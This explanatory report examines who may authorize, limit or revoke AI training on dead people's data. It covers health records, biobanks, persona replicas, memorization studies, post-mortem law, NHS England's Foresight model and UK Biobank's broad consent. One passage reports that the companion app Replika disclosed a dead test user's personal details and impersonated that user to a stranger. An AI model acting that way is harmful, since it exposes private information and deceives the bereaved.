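# Consent and Family Authority over Training AI Models on the Data of the Dead

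## What data the dead leave behind and how AI uses it

When a person dies, most of the information about them survives. Hospitals keep the medical file, and a biobank, which stores biological samples and linked health data for research, may hold the person's blood and genome sequence. Phones, relatives and internet companies hold the messages, photographs and recordings. AI developers can use this material in two ways. They can add it to a very large collection from which a model learns general patterns, such as which illnesses tend to follow which. Or they can use one person's material alone to build a persona replica, an AI system that imitates that person's speech, voice, face or manner (also called a griefbot, deadbot or generative ghost). In both cases the dead person can no longer agree or refuse, and relatives, executors, hospitals and companies may each claim the right to decide.

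### What survives, and who holds it

| Kind of data | Usual holders | Who else appears in it |
|---|---|---|
| Health records and scans | Hospitals, clinics, insurers, firms that pool records | Relatives, through family history |
| Genome | Biobanks, hospital laboratories, consumer testing companies | Blood relatives, who share much of it |
| Messages and email | Messaging companies, the person's own devices, every recipient | Everyone who wrote back |
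| Social media posts | The platform | Friends and family in the posts |
| Photographs, video, voice recordings | Phones, cloud accounts, relatives | Anyone in the picture or on the line |
| Chatbot histories | The AI company | Anyone the user discussed |

Relatives who want access to a dead person's online account face different rules at each company. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou, 2025) compares company policies and finds that Google considers requests for data from close relatives, while Microsoft asks for a court order or subpoena. Apple lets users name a legacy contact, who can open selected files after the user's death with an access key and a death certificate. X will deactivate an account at a verified family member's request but will not release its contents. Meta's legacy contacts can manage a memorial page but cannot read messages.

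A decade of ordinary messaging makes a large archive, and most of it may be other people's words. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, collected 434,085 messages that the lead author had exchanged with 2,949 people on six platforms from 2013 to 2024. He had written only 38.9% of them. He copied his iMessages from a database on his own Mac, exported WhatsApp chats from the app, and requested downloads from Meta and two dating services. A relative with the Mac and its password could copy the iMessages the same way without asking any company.

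A holder of health records may not know that a patient has died. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the medical-records company Epic trained on Cosmos, a pool of records from more than 300 million patients with names and other direct identifiers removed. Each recorded death becomes an item in the patient's timeline, followed by the cause if the record gives one. Hospitals consistently record deaths on their own premises but can miss deaths at home, and the model cannot tell patients whose deaths were missed from living patients who stopped coming. A rule requiring new permission after a patient's death would therefore miss some of the dead.

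Developers cannot simply leave the dead out, because a model can learn to predict death only from data on people who have died. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) drew on about 503,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. By July 2020, roughly 32,000 of them had died, and about 94% were still alive. Death was among the events the resulting model predicted best.

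Chatbot histories are the newest kind of data the dead leave behind. According to van Kempen and colleagues, OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models unless the user opts out, so the default stays in place if a user dies without changing it. The researchers also filled six test accounts with invented personal details and then posed as a bereaved friend. ChatGPT refused to disclose the details or impersonate the dead user, while Replika, a companion app, disclosed the details and impersonated the user.

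### General training

An AI model of the kind at issue consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. The developer takes a sequence from the data, such as a sentence, and hides what comes next. The model assigns a probability to every possible next item, and the training program then adjusts each weight slightly to make the true item more probable. After billions of repetitions, the model can predict, and so generate, sequences like those in the data.

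The items, or tokens, are fragments of words in a chatbot and medical events in Epic's model, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result, a prescription or a gap of six months. Epic's first stage of training used 320 billion tokens, about one pass through the whole collection, so an average patient supplied roughly a thousand.

The weights cannot store all of that. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so the models could predict them only by storing them. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. One well-known language model has 8 billion weights and learned from about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits each, its weights could hold about a two-thousandth of that text. At the same rate, Epic's 4.3 billion weights could hold some 50 bits per patient, or about six letters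 of plain text. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate comes from small language models and a model does not divide its capacity evenly.

Some records can leave a much deeper trace in a model than the average record. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) say a model has memorized a training sequence when it gives that sequence an unusually high probability, beyond what it gives comparable text it never saw. Extraction is the narrower case in which someone gets the sequence back with a prompt. A model may hold traces that no prompt recovers, and a correct completion may be only a good guess. One model they tested reproduced ten-token endings of unseen Wikipedia passages about a quarter as often as endings from its training data.

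Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, attached a random label, A or B, to the records of 228,508 hospital patients to separate recall from guessing. They then tested whether the trained model could recover a patient's label from the rest of the record. Because the labels were random, medical knowledge could not help the model guess them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.549 for patients in its training data and 0.5 for others. A second model, which they deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients, scored 1.

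Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, found serious leakage under more realistic conditions. They adapted existing language models to 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, and the adapted models reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information. A manual check of 200 outputs found 98 further cases of potentially sensitive content, including family relationships. The two results are compatible, since Li and colleagues used fewer than a twentieth as many patients and worked with language models, which can repeat whole phrases. One patient's trace can fairly be called diffuse in a pool of hundreds of thousands, but a hospital that adapts a model to its own few thousand patients should not assume the same.

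The risk also depends on who is querying the model. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) reports that a health-record model's predictions of stigmatized diagnoses were close to random when it was given only a patient's demographic details, but improved markedly when it was given the first 50 entries of the record. Much of that improvement is ordinary medical inference, but it is not clear that all of it is. For a 48-year-old with a history of falls and no sign of a drinking problem, 31% of the generated histories included alcohol abuse. The people best able to extract a dead patient's secrets are therefore likely to be those who already know most of the history, including relatives.

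### Persona replicas

Builders of replicas usually start with a general model trained on the language of millions of other people, then add the dead person's data. Methods of adding this data differ in how much they need and how far the output can depart from what the person said.

The most restrained design generates no new content. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes the futurist Ray Kurzweil's "Fredbot," which answers questions about his late father only with exact quotations from the father's papers. Such software cannot invent quotations, but it can mislead through the ones it selects. The paper reserves the term "generative ghost" for systems that produce new content, such as an in-character opinion on events after the person's death.

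**Prompting** is the simplest way to get new content. The builder writes a description of the person and places it, with samples of their words, before the user's question, leaving the model's weights unchanged. A few thousand words can be enough. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites work in which a model received the transcript of a two-hour interview, about 6,500 words, and then answered survey questions as that person. Its normalized accuracy was 0.83, compared with 0.74 when it had only demographic facts such as age and sex. Much of what such a replica gets right, it would therefore also get right about anyone similar, and it fills gaps in the transcript with what similar people tend to say.

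**Retrieval** suits an archive too long for a prompt. Software cuts the archive into short passages and indexes them by meaning. For each question, it adds the closest passages to the prompt, so the reply can draw on anything the person wrote about the subject. Wellyanto and colleagues used the 50 closest passages for each reply. They added a personality test, notes on the author's writing habits, and a 2,400-word autobiography that he wrote for the purpose. The dead can supply these only if they prepared them while alive. If relatives write them instead, the replica will partly reflect the relatives' view of the person.

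In their trial, friends and colleagues chatted by text with the replica and a human at the same time and guessed which was the author. They picked the replica over a friend impersonating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and the author over the replica in 13 of 20. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, and the replica ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is several generations old, so the trial shows little about the limits of current systems.

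**Fine-tuning** continues a model's training on one person's data, which puts their habits into the weights. It needs far more material than a prompt does. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 72,652 messages from a volunteer's private chats over about ten years. Fine-tuning captured the style of the chats, retrieval did better on opinions and preferences, and the two together did best. Strangers found some of the imitations more plausible than the volunteer's real replies, but people who had known the volunteer for at least three years did not. The model was small by present standards. A mourner might get different answers from systems built on the same archive. When the researchers asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned version named mysteries and science fiction, the retrieval version named action and fantasy, and the combined version named science fiction.

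A replica fine-tuned on one person's messages has an even more limited training set than the small datasets in the hospital experiments. Its builder should expect the model to retain some passages from those messages, including passages that other people wrote.

**Voice cloning** needs the least data of all. The system in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) copies a voice from three seconds of audio and can then speak any text in that voice, in ten languages. A voicemail greeting is therefore enough. The model in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Anyone can download both models and then use them without a company's involvement. The words come from whoever types them or from a text replica, so nothing in the dead person's record limits what the voice can say. Faces need little data too. Spitale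 and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, describe Chinese firms that turn an uploaded photograph into a moving, speaking avatar for as little as 20 yuan, about three dollars.

### Three powers and three claimants

Disputes over these data and their uses center on three powers. To authorize is to give the permission a use should have before it begins. To limit is to set conditions on the use, such as which data, for what purpose, for how long and for what audience. To revoke is to withdraw permission and have the use stop. A person may have one power without another, such as the right to authorize a replica but no practical way to end it.

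Three parties claim these powers. The first is the person, who can exercise all of them while alive, but only in advance and only over uses they can imagine. The second is the family or the estate, which are not always the same people. The next of kin are the relatives whom law or practice treats as speaking for the dead person. The estate is the legal successor to the person's property and some rights, and its executor may be a solicitor or an estranged spouse. The third is the institution that holds the data, which bases its claim on the terms under which it collected the data and often on the value of the research. It also has the files, which in practice can matter more than anyone's entitlement, especially as European data protection law does not cover the dead. The person's correspondents belong to none of these groups, although they are often alive and wrote much of the archive.

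In an invented case, Helen Marsh, a retired school secretary, dies at 68, leaving a son, a daughter and a second husband, who is her executor. Her hospital has her records, and her phone has eleven years of family messages and some voicemails. In her last year she talked to a chatbot about her illness, more frankly than she talked to her children.

Suppose the hospital adds Helen's de-identified record to a pool of millions and the chatbot company trains its next model on her conversations. Whether Helen herself agreed depends on whether a form she signed years ago covered this kind of use and whether leaving a setting unchanged counted as consent. Her family will probably never learn of either use. If they did and objected, the hospital might be unable to identify her record, and the company would have to turn to machine unlearning, a set of still imperfect methods for removing the influence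 of particular data from a trained model.

Suppose Helen's son uploads the family messages and a voicemail to a replica service. Neither the hospital nor the chatbot company is involved, and Helen never expressed a view. Her daughter, who wrote a third of the messages, wants the replica shut down. Her husband, as executor, thinks the decision is his, and he wants to know whether the replica will comment on his remarriage. If the son also has the password to Helen's chatbot account, he can add those conversations. Training the company's general model on them would have changed its weights very slightly, but the replica uses them to tell her grandchildren, in her voice, things about her illness that she had chosen not to tell them.

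## What the law protects after death

Most data protection and research law covers only living people, so it would not limit what Helen Marsh's hospital or chatbot company could do with her data after her death. Some older or narrower rules still apply, including medical secrecy, American privacy protections that last fifty years, a handful of national statutes, and state laws on opening a dead person's accounts.

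### The default

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most handling of personal data in the European Union. Under Recital 27, it "does not apply to the personal data of deceased persons", but member states may make their own rules for such data. Recitals, which are part of the preamble, guide interpretation but are not binding in themselves, according to ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, an online reprint. The binding articles protect any "natural person", which lawyers read as a living person. In British law, the Data Protection Act 2018 explicitly defines personal data as information about a "living individual".

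The American counterpart for research is the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human participants that federal agencies conduct or fund. It defines a human subject as "a living individual" about whom a researcher gathers information through contact, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains or uses. Research on dead people alone therefore needs no approval from an institutional review board, the committee that vets research with human participants (Hendricks-Sturrup and Lu, 2024, *A Survey of Individuals' Willingness to Share Real-World Data Post-Mortem with Researchers*).

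If a developer holds the hospital records of 10,000 dead patients, the GDPR does not require her to have a legal basis for training a model on those records, and it gives nobody the right to demand that she erase one. The Common Rule does not require her to get consent or ethics review.

A developer has less freedom if the records also describe the living. In a 2021 legal brief, GA4GH, an international alliance that sets standards for sharing genomic data, explains that relatives become data subjects when a dead person's file reveals information linked to those relatives. Iceland's Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2003, when it let a woman keep her dead father's records out of a national database. The GDPR also still covers the living patients in a pool that includes both the living and the dead. A developer who cannot tell which patients have died, as Epic often cannot, has good reason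 to treat everyone as living. The safeguards on the pool then protect the dead too, although no one can exercise individual rights for them.

If a participant dies during a study, GA4GH advises researchers, as good practice, to keep to the ethics committee's conditions and any wishes the person expressed. If the person expressed none, GA4GH considers it reasonable to presume no objection. This presumption favours whoever holds the data, because few people leave instructions about research and few biobank consent forms mention death.

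### Medical secrecy and the fifty-year rule

A doctor's duty of confidentiality continues after the patient dies. *Stakeholders' perspectives on the post-mortem use of genetic and health-related data* (Bak, Ploem et al., 2019) reports general agreement on this in Europe, with exceptions for research. Some of these exceptions are wide. Dutch law, for example, allows researchers to use a patient's data if the patient consented while alive or can no longer be asked because they have died. Relatives there have no legal authority over data already collected.

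English courts have also treated the duty of confidence as surviving death. Under the Access to Health Records Act 1990, a dead patient's executor, or anyone with a legal claim arising from the death, can apply to see the patient's record. A patient can block this in advance by having the doctor add a note to the file, but the note does not govern research.

In the United States, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects identifiable health information for 50 years after death. Until 2013 the protection had no end date. The rule treats the executor, or whoever else has authority over the estate under state law, as if they were the patient. Helen's husband could therefore obtain her file or authorize a disclosure, but her children could not do so just because they are her children. A hospital may give relatives who were involved in her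 care the information relevant to that involvement, unless the hospital knows she had objected.

HIPAA's fifty years of protection after death are much weaker for research than they appear. A hospital may give a researcher identifiable records of the dead without authorization from the estate. The researcher must assure the hospital that the request is solely for research on dead people and that the research needs the information, and must supply proof of death if asked. HIPAA gives patients no right to forbid this in advance. They can request restrictions, but the hospital can generally refuse. HIPAA does not cover records that meet its standard for de-identification. It also does not cover messages on a phone or conversations with an ordinary consumer chatbot, because it binds only health providers, insurers and the firms that work for them.

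### National exceptions in Europe

Several EU countries have made their own rules on the data of the dead, as Recital 27 of the GDPR allows. These laws differ on who can act, for how long, and what a person can settle in advance.

| Country | Who may act after the death | For how long | What the person can settle in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | The law names no relative, but data holders must keep following the GDPR | 10 years | Consent given in life still counts, but important research can proceed without it |
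| Estonia | Heirs, whose consent is necessary if the person left none and no other legal basis applies | 10 years, or 20 if the person died a minor | The person can consent, or decide that the consent ends at death |
| Italy | Anyone with an interest of their own, the person's agent, or someone with family reasons that merit protection | No fixed limit | A written ban, effective only against online services |
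| Spain | Relatives, partners, heirs, and anyone the person appointed | No fixed limit | An express ban, though heirs can still see data about the person's assets |
| Hungary | The person's appointee, or else the first close relative to act, who has narrower rights | 5 years | The person can appoint someone or exclude relatives |
| France | The person's appointee, or else the heirs, mainly to settle the estate and close accounts | No fixed limit | Directions on storage, erasure and disclosure, and a written refusal of health research |

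The French rule comes closest to giving the person control over training. Under France's data protection act, researchers may use information about the dead for health research unless the person refused in writing while alive. If Helen had refused, her hospital record would stay out of a medical model, whatever her family wanted. In Italy, she could ban her son in writing from requesting her chatbot history, but the ban would have no effect at the hospital.

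Most of these laws let relatives intervene, for example by asking to see, correct or delete data, but they seldom require a data holder to ask the family first. Estonia is the main exception, and it has reduced the family's role. Bak and colleagues report that an earlier Estonian law required permission from next of kin, whereas the person's own consent now suffices for the first ten years after death. Relatives who do not know about a training run cannot use a right to intervene, and GA4GH notes that data holders in Spain have no duty to inform them.

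### Who may open the accounts

American states regulate access to a dead person's online accounts through the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (RUFADAA), a model law that the Uniform Law Commission completed in 2015 and most states have adopted. A fiduciary here is someone with a legal duty to manage another person's affairs, such as an executor or trustee. The law ranks the possible sources of the user's instructions as follows:

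1. **The platform's own tool.** If the user gave a direction through a tool such as Google's Inactive Account Manager or Apple's Legacy Contact, that direction overrides a will, provided the user could change it at any time.
2. **A will, trust, power of attorney or other record.** This applies if the user gave no direction through a tool. Like a direction in the tool, it overrides a contrary clause in terms that the user accepted merely by signing up.
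3. **The terms of service.** These apply if the user left no instruction.

If none of the three addresses the question, the law treats the content of messages differently from everything else. An executor can obtain a log of who wrote to whom and when, and can usually obtain stored files such as photographs. The company does not have to release the messages themselves unless the user consented or a court orders it.

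Suppose Helen lived in an American state, made her husband executor, and named her daughter as her Apple legacy contact. The daughter would have the better claim to the files in that account. If Helen had named no legacy contact and her will did not mention her accounts, her husband could probably obtain her photographs and a log of her emails, but not the emails themselves. An executor with authority over a dead person's belongings also has the right to access a device and any digital asset stored on it, so the husband would be entitled to read the messages on Helen's phone, even though her son has it.

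RUFADAA gives fiduciaries access to digital assets and leaves ownership to other law, although Hendricks-Sturrup and Lu describe it as giving users and their fiduciaries "ownership." It also bars a fiduciary from using this authority to impersonate the user. The drafters probably had in mind an executor who logs in and sends messages as the dead person, but the wording could also be a problem for an executor who obtained an archive this way and built a persona replica from it. RUFADAA does not restrict the company's own use of the account, so a direction to give the daughter access would not stop the chatbot company from training on Helen's conversations.

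### Foresight

In May 2025, two London universities announced Foresight, a model trained on health records from almost everyone in England. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) described it as a pilot using National Health Service (NHS) data on 57 million people. Foresight works much like Epic's model. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data contained over 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023, and the model has stayed inside the NHS's own secure computing environment. *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by the developers Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives different totals of 51 million patients and 13 billion events.

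The project's data almost certainly included dead patients. *CCU078*, the project's entry in a public register kept by the charity Health Data Research UK, lists the national register of deaths among the datasets and death among the outcomes to be predicted. The general practice data came from a pandemic collection that covered registered patients and those who had died since 1 November 2019. England records more than half a million deaths a year, so the number of dead patients could be around two million. This is an estimate, because neither the register entry nor the case study gives a figure.

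*Towards modeling evolving longitudinal health trajectories with a transformer-based deep learning model* (2024) shows how far developers can go in excluding the dead. The researchers started with Finnish national registers on 7.2 million people and removed everyone who had died before 2016, when their forecast period began. They still needed the deaths between 2016 and 2020 because death was one of the 21 outcomes the model learned to predict.

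NHS England collected the GP data under a government order, not by consent. The health secretary directed the collection under the COVID-19 Public Health Directions 2020, which limited the data to COVID-19 purposes. In a statement to reporters quoted by DESIblitz, NHS England said that the data used for training were anonymised and that the GDPR therefore did not apply.

The campaign group medConfidential disputed this in its complaint to the data protection regulator, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). It argued that the data remain personal after names are replaced with codes, because the dates on which a woman gave birth to three children are almost certainly unique and can be used to find the rest of her history. This argument matters less for the dead, because the GDPR does not cover their data even when names are attached. Confidentiality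 and the COVID-only limit protected their data.

That limit proved weak. Doctors' representatives said they had not known that the data were being used to train an AI model. In June 2025 the RCGP, the professional body for GPs, backed a call for a pause (RCGP 2025), and NHS England told Pulse that it had agreed to one. According to a complaint by the campaign group medConfidential, Health Data Research UK had approved projects through its own board, and NHS England's independent advisers declined to support most of the pending ones when they finally reviewed them. Health Data Research UK maintained that Foresight was a COVID-19 project and that NHS England made the decisions. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the regulator accepted that NHS England was the responsible body. It also reports that a new direction in 2026 allowed the GP data to be reused more widely,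 and that Foresight was still paused after its developers published a paper that August.

Foresight's GP data left out patients who had told their GP not to share their records. ZME Science reports that this opt-out did not cover hospital visits, vaccination records or national registries, and that nobody can remove a record from the model once it is trained. NHS England did not apply the separate national opt-out. A GP opt-out made in life would have kept working after death, since those records were never collected, but relatives had no equivalent way to object. Someone who died in 2021 could have objected to data sharing in general but not to Foresight specifically, which began in December 2023.

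### Newer European laws

The EU's AI Act gives the dead little protection. Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues (2025) conclude in *From bones to bytes* that neither the Act nor the GDPR gives the dead any rights. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document where their training data came from, but they must record why it was originally collected only if it is personal data, a term the Act takes from the GDPR. The Act's rule that chatbots must disclose that they are AI would apply to a persona replica, but it protects the replica's user.

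Under the European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since 2025, public authorities will be able to grant researchers and companies access to health data held across the EU. This access will begin in 2029, and the permitted purposes include training AI systems. Data holders must make available mortality registries and biobanks, among other data. Living people can opt out without giving a reason. The regulation designates no one to opt out for a person who has died, and it does not make clear whether an opt-out made in life still applies after death. Unless national law addresses these gaps, a project like Foresight could obtain the records of the dead through an ordinary permit, and no one would be entitled to object on their behalf.

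## Broad consent in biobanks

Since few laws protect the data of the dead, the permission that people gave while alive is often the strongest limit on what a biobank may do with their samples and records. In most medical research, a scientist explains one study and its risks, and the volunteer agrees to take part. A biobank, however, collects its material years or decades before anyone designs most of the studies that will use it. Biobanks in most countries, though not in France, therefore rely on broad consent, a single permission given at enrolment for a wide range of unspecified future research.

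UK Biobank, which has half a million volunteers, illustrates why study-by-study consent became impractical. According to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, the biobank's data have contributed to more than 18,000 papers. If every ten papers had required one new permission, each participant would have received about 1,800 requests, or more than two a week since researchers first gained access in 2012. People who moved, lost interest or died would have dropped out, and research on causes of death depends on data from those who died.

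*Consent and its discontents* (Barn, 2025) recounts early doubts about broad consent. Some people UK Biobank consulted before it began recruiting wanted to be able to opt out of individual studies. Philosophers including Heather Widdows objected that nobody can give informed consent to research that does not yet exist. Widdows thought participants were really being asked for trust, and that the model would be only as good as the biobank's governance.

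This kind of trust can be reasonable. A client may let a fund manager choose investments without approving each one, because the manager sends regular statements and the client can close the account. Supporters of broad consent rely on similar safeguards.

### What death removes

Ursin and Stuifbergen (2018), in *The ethics of dead participants*, list what a biobank owes people in return for broad consent. It should regularly tell them how it uses their material and give them an easy way to opt out. If the use changes substantially, it should ask for consent again or have an ethics committee reassess the work.

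A dead participant cannot read the news, opt out or renew consent. An ethics committee can still reassess the work, so the justification for broad consent then depends almost entirely on the committee's judgement. When the fund manager's client dies, the heirs take over the account and can close it, but no heir can do the same for a UK Biobank participant. Barn points out that only a competent adult can withdraw, so the biobank keeps control of the data of anyone who has died or lost mental capacity.

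Some philosophers would reply that nobody can harm the dead. Ursin and Stuifbergen disagree, drawing on the work of T. M. Wilkinson. They argue that a living participant would not want the biobank to give their questionnaire to a biographer, even if the participant would never find out. Since the objection does not depend on finding out, it still holds after death.

An outside ethics committee renews its approval of UK Biobank as a whole every few years, but the biobank's own access committee decides on individual applications. People involved with UK Biobank have described access as "relatively permissive". Under UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2011), applicants must explain how their project serves the biobank's stated purpose. UK Biobank (2016) told the ethics committee that it had never turned down an application for being against the public interest. This could be because applicants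 propose only suitable projects or because the standard is low.

Oversight has also changed since the volunteers joined. During recruitment, an independent Ethics and Governance Council monitored the project and reported publicly on it. UK Biobank later replaced the council with an in-house Ethics Advisory Committee. UK Biobank (2025) describes the committee's role as advisory, with the board ultimately responsible. Participants who died before the change cannot withdraw in response to it, as living participants can.

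### What UK Biobank's volunteers signed

Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69 in England, Scotland and Wales. At an assessment centre, each volunteer used a touchscreen to agree to a series of statements, which UK Biobank's *Consent Form* (2006) reproduces. In one, the volunteer permits access to their medical records, and long-term storage and use of this and other information, for "health-related research purposes (even after my incapacity or death)". Another uses the same words for blood and urine samples, and in it the volunteer also gives up all rights to them.

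The only answer printed beside each statement is "I agree", so a volunteer who welcomed research during their lifetime but not after death could not record that on the form. UK Biobank's *Consent Form for the imaging assessment* (2014), which participants signed before having body scans, repeats the phrase about incapacity or death.

Suppose Helen Marsh had joined UK Biobank in 2008, aged 51, and died at 68. She would have agreed that research on her data could continue after her death. The consent form does not mention AI, so whether a company could train a model on her records would depend on whether that counts as "health-related research".

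### The rules for AI models

UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* sets out what researchers may do when they train a model on participant-level data, meaning the records of individual people rather than totals and averages. The rules differ for each part of the work.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Model architecture and software | The researcher keeps them and may license them to others |
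| Parameters learned from UK Biobank data (the weights) | The researcher owns them but must return them to UK Biobank, which can make them available to other researchers |
| Trained model | The researcher may use it and share it, unless it could expose participant-level data |
| Participant-level data | The researcher must keep them out of publicly available generative models and off searchable websites |

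Before sharing a trained model, the researcher must decide whether anyone using it could do any of the following:

- retrieve all or part of participants' actual records
- generate equivalent records, whether real or synthetic
- work with the model much as if they had the records themselves

If so, UK Biobank regards sharing the model as giving direct access to the data, which its agreement with researchers forbids.

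This test is demanding on paper, but the researcher who wants to share the model is the one who applies it, and UK Biobank specifies no method or threshold. The hospital experiments by Stibbe and colleagues suggest that the result depends heavily on how many patients a model learns from and how long it trains on them. A researcher who adapts a model to a few hundred UK Biobank participants with a rare disease therefore has more to check than one who uses the whole cohort.

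The ban on generating synthetic records is harder to interpret. A model that predicts the next event in a medical history, such as the one Shmatko and colleagues trained on UK Biobank data, can produce a whole invented history if it is run repeatedly. On a strict reading, researchers could not share any model of this type. Researchers might answer that an invented patient is not "equivalent" to a real one, and the wording allows either reading.

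The rule against public generative models covers accidental as well as deliberate use. Posting records on GitHub, a code-sharing website, breaks it because AI developers can collect whatever is public. Researchers have repeatedly posted records there. BMJ Group reports that UK Biobank has issued at least 80 legal takedown notices, and that one file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates. Removing a file does not affect a model already trained on it. After participants' records were found for sale on a Chinese website, a UK Biobank review (2026) also acknowledged a continuing risk from copies that researchers downloaded before 2024.

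All these rules apply to the data whether or not the participant is alive, so the contract gives the dead some of the protection they lose under the GDPR. Enforcement depends on UK Biobank, because the contract is between the biobank and the researcher's institution.

### Whether the signature covers training

The simplest argument that broad consent covers AI training is that participants agreed to a purpose and left the methods to researchers. Biobanks are not generally expected to ask for new consent when statisticians invent a technique, and a model that predicts heart disease helps prevent illness, which is part of the purpose stated on the consent form. UK Biobank calls the use of AI "reasonable (and indeed inevitable)". When the GDPR took effect, UK Biobank (2018) told participants that they would expect its uses of their data because the information materials and consent form had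 described them.

Barn draws the opposing argument from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who holds that people always consent to an action under some description, so someone who agrees to it under one description has not necessarily agreed to it under another. Helen might have been content for scientists to study her records, yet hesitated if she had read that a company could use them to build a product that it would own and license.

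A dispute over tissue is a close precedent. UK Biobank asked the regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, whether consent to use medical records also covered biopsies that hospitals had kept with those records. *The research relationship* (Thompson, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) describes the reply. The regulator noted that the form did not mention tissue. About half of those who answered UK Biobank's own survey had not realised that their records might include it. The regulator reasoned that participants might therefore be surprised and that further consent might be necessary.

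AI would fare no better under the same reasoning, since the form does not mention it and few volunteers in 2006 could have imagined a company licensing a set of weights. The precedent is limited, however, because a special law governs tissue, whereas data protection law allows research without consent. Barn explains that UK Biobank's legal basis for processing living participants' data is its legitimate interests and the public interest, and that it treats consent as an ethical requirement rather than a legal basis. It must still weigh participants' interests, which is why it asked in 2018 whether they would expect the use. Neither the GDPR nor this test applies after a participant dies, so the ethical meaning of the signature matters more for the dead than for the living.

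In 2022 and 2023, Thompson and colleagues, some of whom work for UK Biobank, ran 12 focus groups with 94 of its participants about stored tissue. Many had forgotten what they had agreed to, and some had never thought about stored tissue, but they did not want UK Biobank to ask for their consent again. They thought that repeated requests would waste money and drive people away, and that the biobank was better placed than they were to judge research. The researchers concluded that participants saw consent as the "opening act" of a relationship, and that maintaining the relationship matters more than the exact wording of the original consent form.

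These discussions are the best evidence for the view that the original consent can cover AI, although they were not about AI. The volunteers were probably among the more committed participants, and a UK Biobank employee attended each session to answer questions after the discussion. The volunteers also attributed their trust to regular communication, reminders that they could leave, and the absence of any scandal.

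Involve's *Deepening UK Biobank Participant Engagement* recommends closer contact with participants, partly so that consent "is indeed ongoing and covers innovations", but the biobank cannot do this with participants who have died. Tens of thousands died before generative AI came into common use and before the scandals that BMJ Group says have tarnished UK Biobank's reputation. But these people agreed that research could continue after their death, knowing they would not be there to supervise it. That is good evidence that they would have accepted a new method of studying disease, but much weaker evidence about who else they would have allowed to use their data, or for what other purposes.

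### Uses that Barn says nobody agreed to

UK Biobank's information leaflet stated that researchers in commercial companies "looking for new treatments" could get access to the data. Barn argues that this example hid the full range of commercial uses. UK Biobank has also approved access for insurance companies that wanted to train risk-prediction algorithms. 23andMe, a consumer genetic testing company that later filed for bankruptcy, obtained access twice in 2022.

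Barn argues that participants did not receive enough information for their consent to be valid. Barn also argues that even valid consent would not cover some uses, because they fall outside the biobank's stated purpose. For instance, insurers have an interest in charging people with a high genetic risk more or refusing to cover them, and Barn considers this contrary to the public interest. UK Biobank once stated that it was "virtually impossible" to see the tobacco industry meeting its requirements, and Barn suggests that it should judge insurers the same way.

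Some approved projects have also led to products that participants probably did not expect. One researcher gained access in 2015 to study the genetics of height, body mass index and cognitive ability, and later co-founded Genomic Prediction, which screens embryos for people undergoing IVF. It now screens only for disease risk. Another company, Heliospect Genomics, gained access in 2023. An undercover investigation found it claiming that its methods could raise a child's IQ by more than six points.

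In 2023, *The Observer* reported that insurers had received data from UK Biobank. Rory Collins, then the biobank's chief executive, called the account "extremely misleading", according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers' knowledge* (2023). He said that every participant had consented to health research in the public interest by academic and commercial organisations. UK Biobank argues that research to assess disease risk more accurately is health-related and benefits the public, even if an insurer does it.

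The newspaper had also reported early assurances that insurers would not get the data. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank responds to claim it shared data with insurance companies*, UK Biobank replied that the information it gave volunteers from 2007 contained no such assurance. Barn quotes a narrower assurance from the leaflet, that insurers and employers "will not be given any individual's information". She reads it as ruling out only the sharing of identifiable records, but thinks people took it to mean that insurers would get no data at all.

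De-identification does not answer the whole objection. In *Asserting the public interest in health data*, Metcalf and Sadowski dispute UK Biobank's claim that it adequately protects participants from discrimination by insurers. Such discrimination could still affect a participant's children after her death. An insurer that trained a model partly on Helen's genome could use it to price policies for her children, who each share about half her DNA, without knowing that she had taken part.

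Barn's case is most persuasive on insurers. Before recruitment, some respondents to UK Biobank's consultation had raised insurance research as a concern, so the biobank could have named it in the leaflet. The embryo-screening cases are harder to blame on the consent form, and Barn concedes that such consequences are difficult to foresee when a project is approved.

UK Biobank's AI rules make this problem more pressing. They let a researcher share a trained model with third parties on whatever terms the researcher reasonably thinks fit. They impose a test concerning the exposure of records, but no condition on what the third party does with the model. A company could train a model for an approved study of disease and then license it to a business whose own application the participants would have opposed.

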